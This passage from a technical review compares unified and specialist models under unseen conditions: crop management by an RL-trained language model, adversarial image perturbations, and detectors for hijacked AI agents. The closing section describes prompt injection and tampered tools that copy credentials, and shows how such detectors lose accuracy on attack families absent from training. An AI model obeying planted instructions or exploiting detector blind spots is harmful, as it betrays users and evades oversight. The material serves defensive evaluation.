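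Results on such transitions are mixed. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) cites models that were given the parameter value and correctly extrapolated to a new regime, including reservoir computers (networks in which only the output layer is trained). It also cites failures to predict a collapse absent from training, and concludes that neither the architecture nor low single-step error guarantees success. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) adds that existing methods often need strong assumptions, such as a known list of ways the parameter could enter the equations.

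By contrast, inputs can look very different without any change of regime. *Into the danger zone* (2026) tests networks that predict steady flow through porous material. The networks were trained on randomly varying materials, but with more data they kept improving, slowly, even on materials whose properties jumped abruptly between two levels.

The usual error measure, average pointwise error, can also fail to show that a model has missed the flow regime. In Winkler and Stoll's wake tests, models that predicted the whole trajectory at once damped the oscillation almost to nothing, while the best step-by-step model kept 90 per cent of its power. Yet under extrapolation, a damped model scored better on average pointwise error. If the true signal is sin t and a model predicts sin(t + φ), which is correct except for a timing shift of φ, the mean squared error is 1 − cos φ. A flat prediction of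 0 has an error of 0.5, so it scores better whenever the other model's timing is off by more than a sixth of a cycle. A model that predicts the first vortex on the wrong side of the cylinder is off by half a cycle, and its error is 2, four times that of a model that predicts no vortices.

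## A language model managing crops under unseen combinations of conditions

The models in the earlier cases received the task parameter as a number or had to infer it from data. A language model can read a description of the task, which can introduce a new objective or a new list of allowed actions as easily as a new mass. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model given such a description can manage crops under combinations of conditions absent from its training.

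They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion weights, by reinforcement learning in three crop simulators called WOFOST, DSSAT and Cycles. In most tasks, the model decides every ten days whether to fertilise or irrigate, and the simulator then grows the crop until the next decision. Each prompt lists the current observations and the allowed actions, and states the objective as a formula. For maize, the profit formula is

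profit = yield − 3.5 × nitrogen − 0.05 × irrigation,

with yield and nitrogen in kilograms per hectare and irrigation in millimetres. Adding 20 kg of nitrogen therefore pays only if it produces more than 70 kg of extra grain. The prompt doesn't explain how the simulated crop responds to nitrogen, so the model has to learn that in training.

The model writes brief reasoning and then an action in a fixed format. If the software can't read the answer as an allowed action, the field usually gets nothing at that step. Gui and colleagues also trained versions that answer without reasoning, but many learned to do nothing. Unless marked otherwise, the scores below are averages over three training runs of models that reason.

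### Doing nothing or an untrained model as the baseline

Returns differ in size between simulators, so Gui and colleagues rescale them with two fixed policies. One does nothing, and the other follows a scripted schedule based on farming advice:

normalised return = (R − R_nothing) / |R_script − R_nothing|.

On DSSAT, doing nothing earns the equivalent of 1.07 tonnes of grain per hectare and the script earns 7.36, so a policy that earns 6.16 gets a score of (6.16 − 1.07)/(7.36 − 1.07) = 0.81. A policy that beats the script scores above 1. On WOFOST the script is so cautious that the language model usually beats it before any reinforcement learning, so a score of 2 there is less impressive than it looks. Scores are comparable only between policies tested on the same task.

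Doing nothing is an easy baseline for a language model to beat, because its training text includes a good deal about farming. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, report that language-model agents with no training on the task managed simulated farms about as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning, and adapted better when the weather changed. The same model before reinforcement learning is therefore a stronger baseline. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind, a language model alone, in a ratio with the same form as recovered gain. It defines the ratio only where the specialist is better.

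### Changing one part of the task

In a test where only the crop changed, Gui and colleagues trained the model on 4, 8 or 16 crops and tested it on four unseen ones, barley, groundnut, pigeon pea and onion. The prompt describes each crop with 23 measured traits, such as its temperature needs and rooting, so a new crop can be compared with the training crops. Average profit on the held-out crops was 1.63 tonnes per hectare after training on 4 crops, 1.73 after 8 and 1.83 after 16, compared with 0.89 for the untrained model and 0.42 for doing nothing.

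It is unclear whether the extra crops helped. The standard deviation between runs was 0.10 with 4 crops and 0.27 with 16, so a rise of 0.20 could be due to chance. The total number of training scenarios also stayed at 1,600, so adding crops left fewer scenarios for each one.

Results differed widely between crops, which the average does not show. On onion, the untrained model already earned 3.74, within the range of 3.42 to 4.21 for the trained models. On groundnut, it lost 0.77 by buying inputs that cost more than they returned, and training brought the result back to roughly that of doing nothing. There were no specialists for the held-out crops. A small conventional network, updated eight times on each batch of data, averaged 1.77, 2.01 and 1.64 on the same crops, so the language model had no clear advantage.

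Changes to the observations mostly did little harm. After training with 15 measurements, the model scored between 4.4 and 5.4 when the researchers renamed them, replaced their names with letters and a glossary, added new ones, or removed the weather or the record of past inputs. Removing the soil nutrients and moisture cut the score to 0.94, below the untrained model's 1.39 with the same fields missing. Without those fields, the observations don't directly show whether the crop needs anything. A specialist trained without them might have learned to estimate soil moisture from rainfall and past irrigation, but Gui and colleagues didn't train one, so it is unclear how much of the loss was avoidable.

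The test of new action menus most resembles the friction and gravity example in the opening section. It gave two groups of models a held-out menu that offered nitrogen and water. Group A had trained on one menu with nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and water, and another with only the three nutrients. Group B had trained on one menu with the three nutrients and another with only water. Compared with the untrained model, group A gained 0.29 and group B lost 0.44.

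Gui and colleagues say this is consistent with the model needing to see the actions together in training. The model can take only one action at each decision, and group B had never had to choose between nitrogen and water. Group A had already trained on a larger set of actions that included all those in the held-out set.

However, the menus also changed the simulated farm. WOFOST treats any input missing from the menu as unlimited, so group B learned to irrigate on fields that never ran short of nutrients. Small neural networks trained on the same two pairs of menus showed the opposite pattern. On the held-out menu, the network trained on group B's menus had an unnormalised return of 4.08, compared with 3.57 for the one trained on group A's. So seeing the actions together can't be the whole explanation for every kind of model.

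Performance suffered least when the objective was new. A model trained only to maximise yield scored about 4.6 when prompted to limit fertiliser waste, compared with 2.66 for the untrained model. Training on yield, profit and water saving raised the score to about 5.1. All four objectives reward a good harvest, so much of what the model learned about growing maize applied to each. A goal that conflicted with a good harvest would be a harder test.

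### Held-out combinations of simulator, actions and objective

For the main comparison, Gui and colleagues trained a unified model on eight combinations of simulator, action menu and objective, and tested it on four others. Each simulator, menu and objective in the held-out combinations also appeared in training, so only the combinations were new. For example, the model trained on DSSAT with yield as the objective and was tested on DSSAT with profit.

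Three of the held-out combinations have a target-trained specialist. The table gives normalised returns, with recovered gain calculated from each baseline.

| Held-out combination | Untrained | Unified | Specialist | Recovered gain from doing nothing | Recovered gain from untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSSAT, profit | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| WOFOST, nitrogen and water, profit | 2.35 | 2.10 | 2.99 | 0.70 | −0.39 |
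| Cycles, profit | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.89 | −0.2 |

The unified model recovers at least 70 per cent of the specialist's gain over doing nothing in every case. But it recovers none of the specialist's gain over the untrained model on WOFOST or Cycles, where training on other combinations slightly lowered the average. On WOFOST, the unified model averages 2.10, the specialist 2.99 and the untrained model 2.35, so the share recovered is 2.10/2.99 = 0.70 relative to doing nothing and (2.10 − 2.35)/(2.99 − 2.35) = −0.39 relative to the untrained model.

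The negative average on WOFOST comes from one bad run. The unified model's three runs scored 2.72, 0.93 and 2.65, which gives recovered gains of 0.58, −2.2 and 0.47 from the untrained model. The bad run also scored lowest on each of the three WOFOST training combinations that the team tested, so it probably trained poorly in general and may not have had a particular weakness in recombination. Three runs are too few to show how often this happens. The specialist's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.06 compared with 1.01 for the unified model.

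On Cycles, the untrained model scored within 0.10 of the specialist, which makes recovered gain unstable. The Cycles test also contains only 13 weather years, each repeated ten times. All three specialist runs still beat all three unified runs, so the specialist's lead is more certain than the exact value of recovered gain.

The recovered gain on DSSAT is the same from both baselines because the untrained model broke the answer format at every decision and so did nothing all season. The 86 per cent therefore includes the gain from learning to write a valid answer, which the unified model could pick up from its training on DSSAT yield.

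One way to estimate the effect of the format is to use the untrained model without reasoning as the baseline, since it always wrote valid answers that way. It scored 0.11 on DSSAT profit, which still gives a recovered gain of 0.84. But this baseline may be too low, because on the WOFOST combination in the table the untrained model scored 2.35 with reasoning and only 0.63 without it. If it had scored 0.5 on DSSAT while reasoning and following the format, the recovered gain would be (0.81 − 0.5)/(0.94 − 0.5) = 0.70. Teaching the untrained model only the format and then testing it would give a proper baseline.

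The specialist is also an imperfect reference. On DSSAT, specialists trained without reasoning scored 1.07, while those that reasoned scored 0.94. The unified model achieves 76 per cent of the non-reasoning specialists' gain over doing nothing.

The two designs also differed in amount of training. The unified model trained on 12,800 prompts (counting repeats), about 1,600 for each combination, while each specialist trained on 3,200 for its single task. Gui and colleagues didn't retrain the unified model with the held-out combinations included, so the results can't separate the effect of holding them out from the effect of negative transfer.

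For DSSAT profit, a useful additional comparison would be the nearest specialist, a model trained only on DSSAT yield. In the WOFOST tests of new objectives, the model trained only on yield scored about 4.8 on profit, not far below the 5.4 of the model trained on three objectives. A DSSAT yield specialist might therefore perform almost as well as the unified model, which would mean that training on the other seven combinations added little.

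In the fourth held-out combination, the model had to limit fertiliser waste on WOFOST with all four inputs available. The unified model averaged 3.95, the untrained model 2.63 and a WOFOST specialist trained for profit 2.76. The unified model beat that specialist in two of three runs. No specialist was trained on this combination, so the recovered gain is unknown.

### Moving specialists between simulators

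Gui and colleagues also tested each profit specialist on the other two simulators.

| Training | WOFOST | DSSAT | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| WOFOST | 2.99 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| DSSAT | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Cycles | 1.94 | 0.31 | 1.08 |

In four of the six transfers, training on one simulator lowered the score on another in every run. The two transfers into DSSAT look better only because the untrained model could not produce a valid answer there. Format errors still lowered some of the transferred scores. One model trained on Cycles gave unreadable answers for 91 per cent of its DSSAT decisions.

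The choice of baseline matters even more for these transfers. Specialists from the other simulators recover 79 to 82 per cent of the Cycles specialist's gain when gains are measured from doing nothing, but their recovered gains are about −0.9 and −1.3 when measured from the untrained model.

The unified model scored 0.81 on DSSAT, much better than the 0.45 and 0.31 of the specialists from the other two simulators. On WOFOST, its average of 2.10 was no better than the DSSAT specialist's 2.13. However, the unified model had trained on other tasks in each simulator, so its advantage on DSSAT may come more from familiarity with DSSAT than from training on several simulators.

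Gui and colleagues suggest that differences in how the simulated crops grow may limit transfer, since the prompt never describes them. They don't claim to have isolated this cause. Moving from one simulator to another also changes the measurements, the available actions and their units, the site and the weather. In Cycles, for example, the model can't irrigate. They also say three runs per design are too few for formal significance tests.

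The main results come from one base model, Qwen. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, the unified model scored 1.10 on DSSAT profit, higher than Qwen's reasoning specialist. Reasoning helped Qwen but made Llama worse on most WOFOST tasks.

### Other language-model agents in unseen environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison outside farming. They trained Qwen2.5 models in five text environments, including a simulated online shop and a grid world. The 7-billion-weight model gained 41 points on average over the untrained model when it was trained on the test environment itself. Training on a different environment raised the score by only 3.4 points.

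In the online shop, the untrained model scored 28.59 and the specialist trained on the shop itself scored 86.50. A model trained to answer questions with a search engine scored 47.07, a recovered gain of 0.32, probably because both tasks involve searching. A model trained on the grid world fell to 10.25, a recovered gain of −0.32. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on that list.

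Xi and colleagues also trained models on two environments in sequence and tested them on the other three. A model trained on a crafting game scored 38.30 in the shop, but further training on the grid world reduced this to 23.0, below the untrained model's score. They trained another model on all five environments together, so none was held out.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found harmful transfer even more often in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They first showed Llama-3.1-8B examples of successful behaviour in three of four environments, then trained it by reinforcement learning in one and tested it in the other three. All twelve transfers scored below the starting model. Training in an online shop environment reduced success on household tasks from 21.9 to 17.0 per cent.

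Adding irrelevant details to the shop's text during training raised household success to 25.8 per cent, higher than before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text forces a model to pick out the relevant information and makes it rely less on patterns specific to one environment. The method raised the total score across unseen environments for each training environment they tried, though it didn't raise every individual score.

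Training on a single source can also improve performance on others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands, which raised its terminal score by 14.2 points. Its scores on software engineering and search, both absent from this stage of training, rose by 11.5 and 11.8 points. The model predicts what an environment will do and doesn't choose actions, so it could not learn habits such as relying on a list of allowed actions.

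Games provide some evidence on unified models. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained one language model on several games at once, and its scores rose by 28.7 per cent on Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, and by 22.9 per cent on Simple Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *Orak* (2025) trained small language models on ten video games, and they improved on two others, Super Mario and 2048. In separate tests on new levels and characters within familiar games, much of the improvement came from producing valid actions more reliably, which also explained part of the gain on DSSAT.

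## Classifying images under adversarial changes of unseen size and type

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels that an attacker chooses so that a classifier gets the image wrong. Unlike the random noise a denoiser handles, it is deliberate, and a change too small for a person to notice can be enough. The task parameters here are the perturbation's size and type. Size is ordered, so both interpolation and extrapolation are possible, while type is a category, and Kirk and colleagues rank unseen categories as the hardest test.

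### Budgets, norms and adversarial training

The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and a norm is the rule for measuring it. For an image stored as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, three norms are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

A 32 × 32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. The table gives measurements of three changes to such an image. Its last row gives the budgets that Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) used for images of this size in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

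| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92.2 |
| One number by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve numbers by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| Budget | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 |

A faint change to the whole image fits only the ℓ∞ budget, and twelve drastic changes fit only the ℓ1 budget. A single change of 0.5 fits both the ℓ2 and the ℓ1 budget.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. It looks for the weights w that solve

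min over w of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its label, δ the perturbation and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The maximum represents the attacker and the minimum the defender.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the maximum. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each step moves every number by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then limits the total change to between −ε and ε. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a number that has already risen by 7/255 can rise by only 1/255 more. After a few steps, training treats the perturbed image as fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. As Maini and colleagues explain, a theorem justifies treating the image as fixed if the attack has found the true maximum, but PGD often finds only an approximation. High accuracy under attack can therefore mean that the classifier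 is robust or that the attack was too weak.

### Training at one size and testing at others

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained specialists at five budgets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is usually stronger than PGD. Budgets are in units of 1/255, and 0 means unaltered images. The last row shows a unified model trained at all five budgets.

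| Trained at | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 27.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 83.7 | 71.3 | 41.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 82.9 | 75.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 80.6 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 26.8 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 57.0 | 31.3 |
| All five, conditioned | 93.9 | 84.3 | 73.9 | 54.7 | 25.3 |

Every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so a classifier that withstands all perturbations at the larger budget also withstands all those at the smaller one. The specialist trained at 8/255 keeps 74.3 per cent accuracy at 1/255. Robustness at a smaller budget does not guarantee robustness at a larger one, and the specialist trained at 1/255 drops to 7.1 per cent at 8/255. Concrete showed a similar asymmetry. Training at a large budget lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 95.1 to 84.1 per cent.

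Using an ensemble did not remove the need for this choice. Under PGD at 8/255, an ensemble with as many weights as five specialists scored 20.1 per cent, while the specialist for that budget scored 43.1 per cent.

Hou and Liu's unified model, the threat conditional network (TCN), receives ε through scale-and-shift layers like those in the particle search. It scored below the specialist in some of their tests, although they report that it matches or beats the best specialist at every budget under every attack they tried. At 8/255, TCN scored 45.2 per cent under PGD, slightly above the specialist's 43.1, but it was six points behind under AutoAttack. With a larger network, TCN scored 24.5 per cent under AutoAttack and the specialist 37.5. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the larger TCN lost even under PGD, scoring 21.8 per cent to the specialist's 39.6.

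Some of this loss may come from the training mix rather than from any conflict between budgets. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, three sevenths of TCN's training examples were unaltered images. Each of the other budgets made up one seventh, whereas the specialist trained only at 8/255.

Hou and Liu also tested budgets absent from training. At 5, 6 and 7/255, TCN scored 64.0, 57.6 and 51.4 per cent, and the best specialist scored 60.1, 54.5 and 48.7. But they gave TCN 8/255 as its input each time, the next larger training budget, so the test doesn't show whether the network can interpolate in ε. The attack was again PGD, which had made TCN look better than the specialist at 8/255, and no specialist was trained at the held-out budgets.

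Giving TCN the true budget doesn't always improve its accuracy. At 4/255 under PGD, it scored 66.4 per cent with the true value as its input and 69.8 with 8/255. The true value helps mainly on unaltered images, where accuracy is 93.9 per cent with an input of 0 and 87.4 with an input of 8/255. But a defender rarely knows which images an attacker has altered, and if the input is 0 when the true budget is 8/255, accuracy falls to 11.7 per cent. A cautious user would leave the input at 8/255, which gives an average of 73.1 per cent over the five budgets under PGD. A blind network trained on varying budgets averaged 71.2, so most of TCN's performance in this setting doesn't depend on knowing the threat.

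### One network for every trade-off

Changing ε is one way to trade accuracy on unaltered images against accuracy on perturbed ones. Another is to fix ε and minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − λ) × loss on the unaltered image + λ × loss on the perturbed image.

The weight λ sets how much the perturbed images count in the training loss, from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (perturbed images only). Normally each value of λ needs its own network, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, trained one network conditioned on λ. For each training image, they drew a λ at random, fed it to the network through scale-and-shift layers and used the same λ in the loss.

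This failed at first because of batch normalisation, a component that rescales each feature using its average and spread over many images. These statistics differ sharply between networks trained with λ = 0 and those trained with any other value. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the first version scored about 62 per cent on perturbed images and below 94 per cent on unaltered ones, and lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 barely changed either score. Wang and colleagues then used two sets of normalisation layers, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values. With this version, changing λ alone could raise accuracy on unaltered images from 94.4 to 97.1 per cent while lowering it on perturbed images from 62.2 to 37.3 per cent.

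They trained this network at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, then tested it at 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They also trained a specialist at each of the six held-out values, and the unified network did about as well or better. Adding 0.6 and 0.8 to its training values made little difference, even though the original set had a wide gap between 0.4 and 1.

Unlike Hou and Liu's test of held-out budgets, this is a proper interpolation test with specialists trained on the target values. However, it covers only one dataset, and it doesn't test unseen threats because ε was 8/255 throughout. The user also chooses λ, so the network always receives the correct value.

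It is less clear what the network learned about λ. Wang and colleagues encoded each value as a random list of numbers, nearly orthogonal to the others, so the code for 0.15 is no closer to the codes for 0.1 and 0.2 than to the code for 1. They also found that networks trained at different non-zero values had largely overlapping feature statistics. The held-out values may have been easy mainly because the tasks are so similar, as with some of the missing particle masses.

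### Training on several types at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways to train a classifier on several types of adversarial change. The average strategy trains on one perturbed copy of each image for every type, while the worst-case strategy trains only on the copy with the highest loss.

Accuracy across several types of change can also be reported as an average or a worst case. If one type fools a classifier on three images out of ten, and another type fools it on three different ones, average accuracy is 70 per cent. Worst-case accuracy, where an attacker picks the more effective type for each image, is 40 per cent.

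On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞ specialist scored 71.0 per cent against ℓ∞ perturbations, but only 16.4 per cent when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The ℓ1 specialist scored 53.1 per cent in the same test. Networks trained on both types scored 59.4 per cent with the average strategy and 61.1 per cent with the worst-case strategy. A unified network that matched each specialist on its own type could have reached 66.2 per cent at best, about five points more than the worst-case strategy achieved.

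An artificial task from the same paper shows how robustness to one type of adversarial change can rule out robustness to another. In a version with convenient numbers, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95 per cent of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1. Their sum has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the correct label 97.7 per cent of the time.

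With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, an attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04. This reverses the mean of their sum and cuts the accuracy of a classifier based on that sum to 2.3 per cent, but doesn't change the sign of the strong feature. With an ℓ1 budget of 2, the attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier based on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack, and one based on the sum resists the ℓ1 attack.

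No classifier can resist both the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. After the ℓ∞ attack, an example from class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features with mean −0.02. After the ℓ1 attack, an example from class −1 has the same distribution. Any answer that is right for one of these examples is wrong for the other, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh stress that real images are far more complex, and the loss they measured on CIFAR-10 was much smaller.

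A better attack during training can reduce the loss of accuracy. The worst-case strategy runs a separate attack for each type and compares the results at the end. The attack by Maini and colleagues compares them at every step. It tries one step under each norm, cuts each result back to that norm's size limit and keeps the one with the highest training loss. Training against it gave 47.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose among ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations, compared with 40.6 per cent for simpler combinations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the scores were 58.4 and 42.1 per cent. These classifiers had trained on every type in the test, so the gain shows that one model can handle several known types better, not that it generalises to a new one.

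### Types absent from training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark for testing networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations against six held-out types: ℓ1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, simulated fog, simulated snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Within each type, the attack optimises details such as the brightness and direction of snowflakes. The benchmark uses 100 classes from the photograph collection ImageNet.

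For each type, the score is

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies after training on that type).

The denominator comes from target-trained specialists, so a score of 100 means the network matched them. The score works like recovered gain with zero accuracy as the baseline. Testing six sizes matters because a network can look robust to small elastic warps but fail on larger ones. The table gives results for several kinds of training, with ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

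| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score on ℓ∞ | Mean score on six held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16, with ℓ2, ε = 4800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4 to 32 improved the score on ℓ∞ perturbations but lowered the score on held-out types, so testing on ℓ∞ alone would have favoured the network that generalised worse. Training on both norms took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training and raised the mean held-out score by only 0.2.

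With the ordinary network as baseline, the recovered gain from these mean scores is (50.7 − 14.0)/(100 − 14.0) = 0.43 for ℓ2 training. For ℓ∞ training, it is 0.33 at ε = 4 and 0.21 at ε = 32. Training on one type of adversarial change therefore helps with others, but recovers less than half of the attainable gain.

More varied training images can also help without any adversarial training. AugMix, a method that mixes several random alterations of each image, raised one network's mean held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2. The network's accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly, to 95.1 per cent. The later revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen* (2019) expanded the collection to nineteen attacks outside the usual norms, eighteen of them new.

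Evidence from text suggests that generalisation to an unseen type of change depends heavily on its similarity to the training type. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares two language-model spam filters, one trained on messages with inserted characters and the other on all the ways of disguising spam used in the tests. On five disguises closely related to character insertion, such as extra spacing or substituted characters, the first filter scored at most 2.3 points lower, and on two of them it did slightly better. The gap rose to 4.0 points for reordered text and 19.8 for homoglyphs, characters from other alphabets that look like the originals.

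*Generalist++* (2025) trains several base learners on different tasks and combines them into one network, so it falls between a unified model and separate specialists. On unseen corruptions such as blur and changes in brightness, the combined network did better than one trained with ordinary adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares design choices on 23 perturbation types across six datasets, and notes that a gap remains between synthetic and real-world perturbations.

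### Fixed perturbations and adapting opponents

The *Generalist++* test uses fixed corruptions that were not chosen to defeat the network. An optimised attack of an unseen type is much harder to withstand. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their fog and snow had little effect on classifiers, while optimised versions caused confident errors. Even in that test, the researchers chose the type and range of sizes in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and change both.

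One way to test a classifier on an unseen kind of perturbation is to combine types it saw separately in training. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ perturbations and on small rotations and shifts, applying only one type to each image. It scored 65.7 per cent when the attacker could choose either type. Accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent when the attacker could combine the two, for example by using half the ℓ∞ budget with half the permitted rotation and shift. On MNIST it fell from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. Robustness to the separate types therefore did not fully carry over to their combination. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

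The attacker can also use a different search method. Most MNIST pixels are black (a value of 0), and Tramèr and Boneh found that training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 produced units that don't respond to values below about 0.3. Raising a black pixel to 0.1 then has no effect on the loss, so PGD has no gradient to follow, an effect they call gradient masking. An ℓ1 attacker can raise a few pixels well above 0.3, but a search that relies on small steps won't find those changes. Their network trained on all three norms appeared robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations under PGD, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its overall accuracy to about 50 per cent. Something similar may explain why TCN lost 20 points when Hou and Liu replaced PGD with AutoAttack, though they did not investigate the cause.

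An attacker who can try several types of change will settle on the one that works best, so an average over held-out types can overstate security. The spam filter handled most unseen disguises well, but a spammer who discovers that it is weak against homoglyphs can put them in every message.

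## Detecting attacks and generated images of kinds absent from training

The classifiers in the previous section had to give the right label despite attacks of limited size. A detector instead has to tell attacks from harmless cases. It may look for hijacked AI agents, computer-generated photographs or neural networks with hidden triggers. Its designers train it on the attacks they know about, but attackers keep inventing others.

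The task parameter here is a category, the kind of attack. A leave-one-family-out test removes a whole family of related attacks from training each time, then tests on that family. Ordinary cross-validation splits the examples at random, often into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the others. Every family then appears in both training and test data, so the score measures performance on new examples of familiar attacks.

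A second weakness of random splits is that attack datasets often contain many slightly different versions of a few originals, and a random split puts some versions in training and others in the test. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks that have a near-copy in its training data and 60 per cent of attacks with no near-copy there. If four fifths of the test attacks have a near-copy, its measured recall (the share of attacks it catches) is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 per cent, even though it would catch only 60 per cent of new attacks.

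King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,358 recorded attacks for *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. The attacks come from at most 127 designs, or about 11 recordings per design, so many are near-copies of one another. If a five-way split ignores the designs, the chance that a test attack's ten near-copies all fall in the test part with it is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Almost every test attack therefore has near-copies in training.

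Near-copies of harmless training cases also inflate the score, because the detector has learned that they are harmless and raises fewer false alarms than it would on unfamiliar ones. Removing a family by name doesn't solve the problem if a closely related one stays in the training data under another name.

### Detectors for hijacked AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can read files, open web pages and run commands for a user. Attackers can hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads or by tampering with one of its tools. King and colleagues recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, some normal and some under attack.

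Each recording pairs the transcript and the descriptions of the agent's tools with a list of system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network. If a tampered tool quietly copies a password into a log, the copying appears in the system calls but not in the transcript.

The team sorted 12 kinds of attack into seven families, such as credential theft, prompt injection and resource exhaustion. They then ran an ordinary five-fold test and a seven-fold test that left one family out of training at a time. The seven-fold test also left out the harmless sessions recorded on the same tool servers as the missing attacks, to keep near-copies of the harmless test sessions out of training.

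The table gives the AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the particle search, here on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AdaBoost and XGBoost are sets of decision trees that use counts, such as the number of files opened. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are small language models that the team fine-tuned on the recordings. Qwen3-235B is a large model that was not fine-tuned but was given 14 labelled sessions in its prompt. Falco is a standard set of fixed rules for system calls.

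| Detector | Transcript: five-fold | Transcript: family removed | System calls: five-fold | System calls: family removed | Both: five-fold | Both: family removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falco | – | – | 0.565 | 0.572 | – | – |
| AdaBoost | 0.872 | 0.689 | 0.905 | 0.733 | 0.975 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.922 | 0.703 | 0.931 | 0.750 | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.847 | 0.829 |
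| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.919 | 0.722 | 0.967 | 0.882 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.925 | 0.688 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.984 | 0.791 |

A designer who relied on the ordinary test would choose the version of Llama that does worse on held-out families. On the ordinary test, Llama scored 0.984 with both transcripts and system calls, and 0.977 with system calls alone. On held-out families, it scored 0.791 with both and 0.922 with system calls alone, the best held-out result in the study. The transcripts may contain wording specific to the training attacks, which a language model can learn to rely on.

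Grouping the sessions differently doesn't fully explain the lower scores in the seven-fold test. Without labelled examples, Qwen3-235B gives each session the same score in both tests because its prompt has nothing to remove, so only the grouping can change its AUROC. With both kinds of evidence, its AUROC fell from 0.764 in the first test to 0.747 in the seven-fold test, while XGBoost's fell by 0.138.

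But the missing family may not account for all of that loss. The seven-fold test also removes near-copies of the attacks, as well as the harmless sessions from the same servers. XGBoost's transcript score fell furthest, from 0.922 to 0.703, and its transcript features include the number of tools and the length of their descriptions, which could almost identify a server. Removing one attack design at a time, while keeping the rest of its family, would show how much of the loss comes from near-copies. Removing only the harmless sessions would measure the effect of unfamiliar servers.

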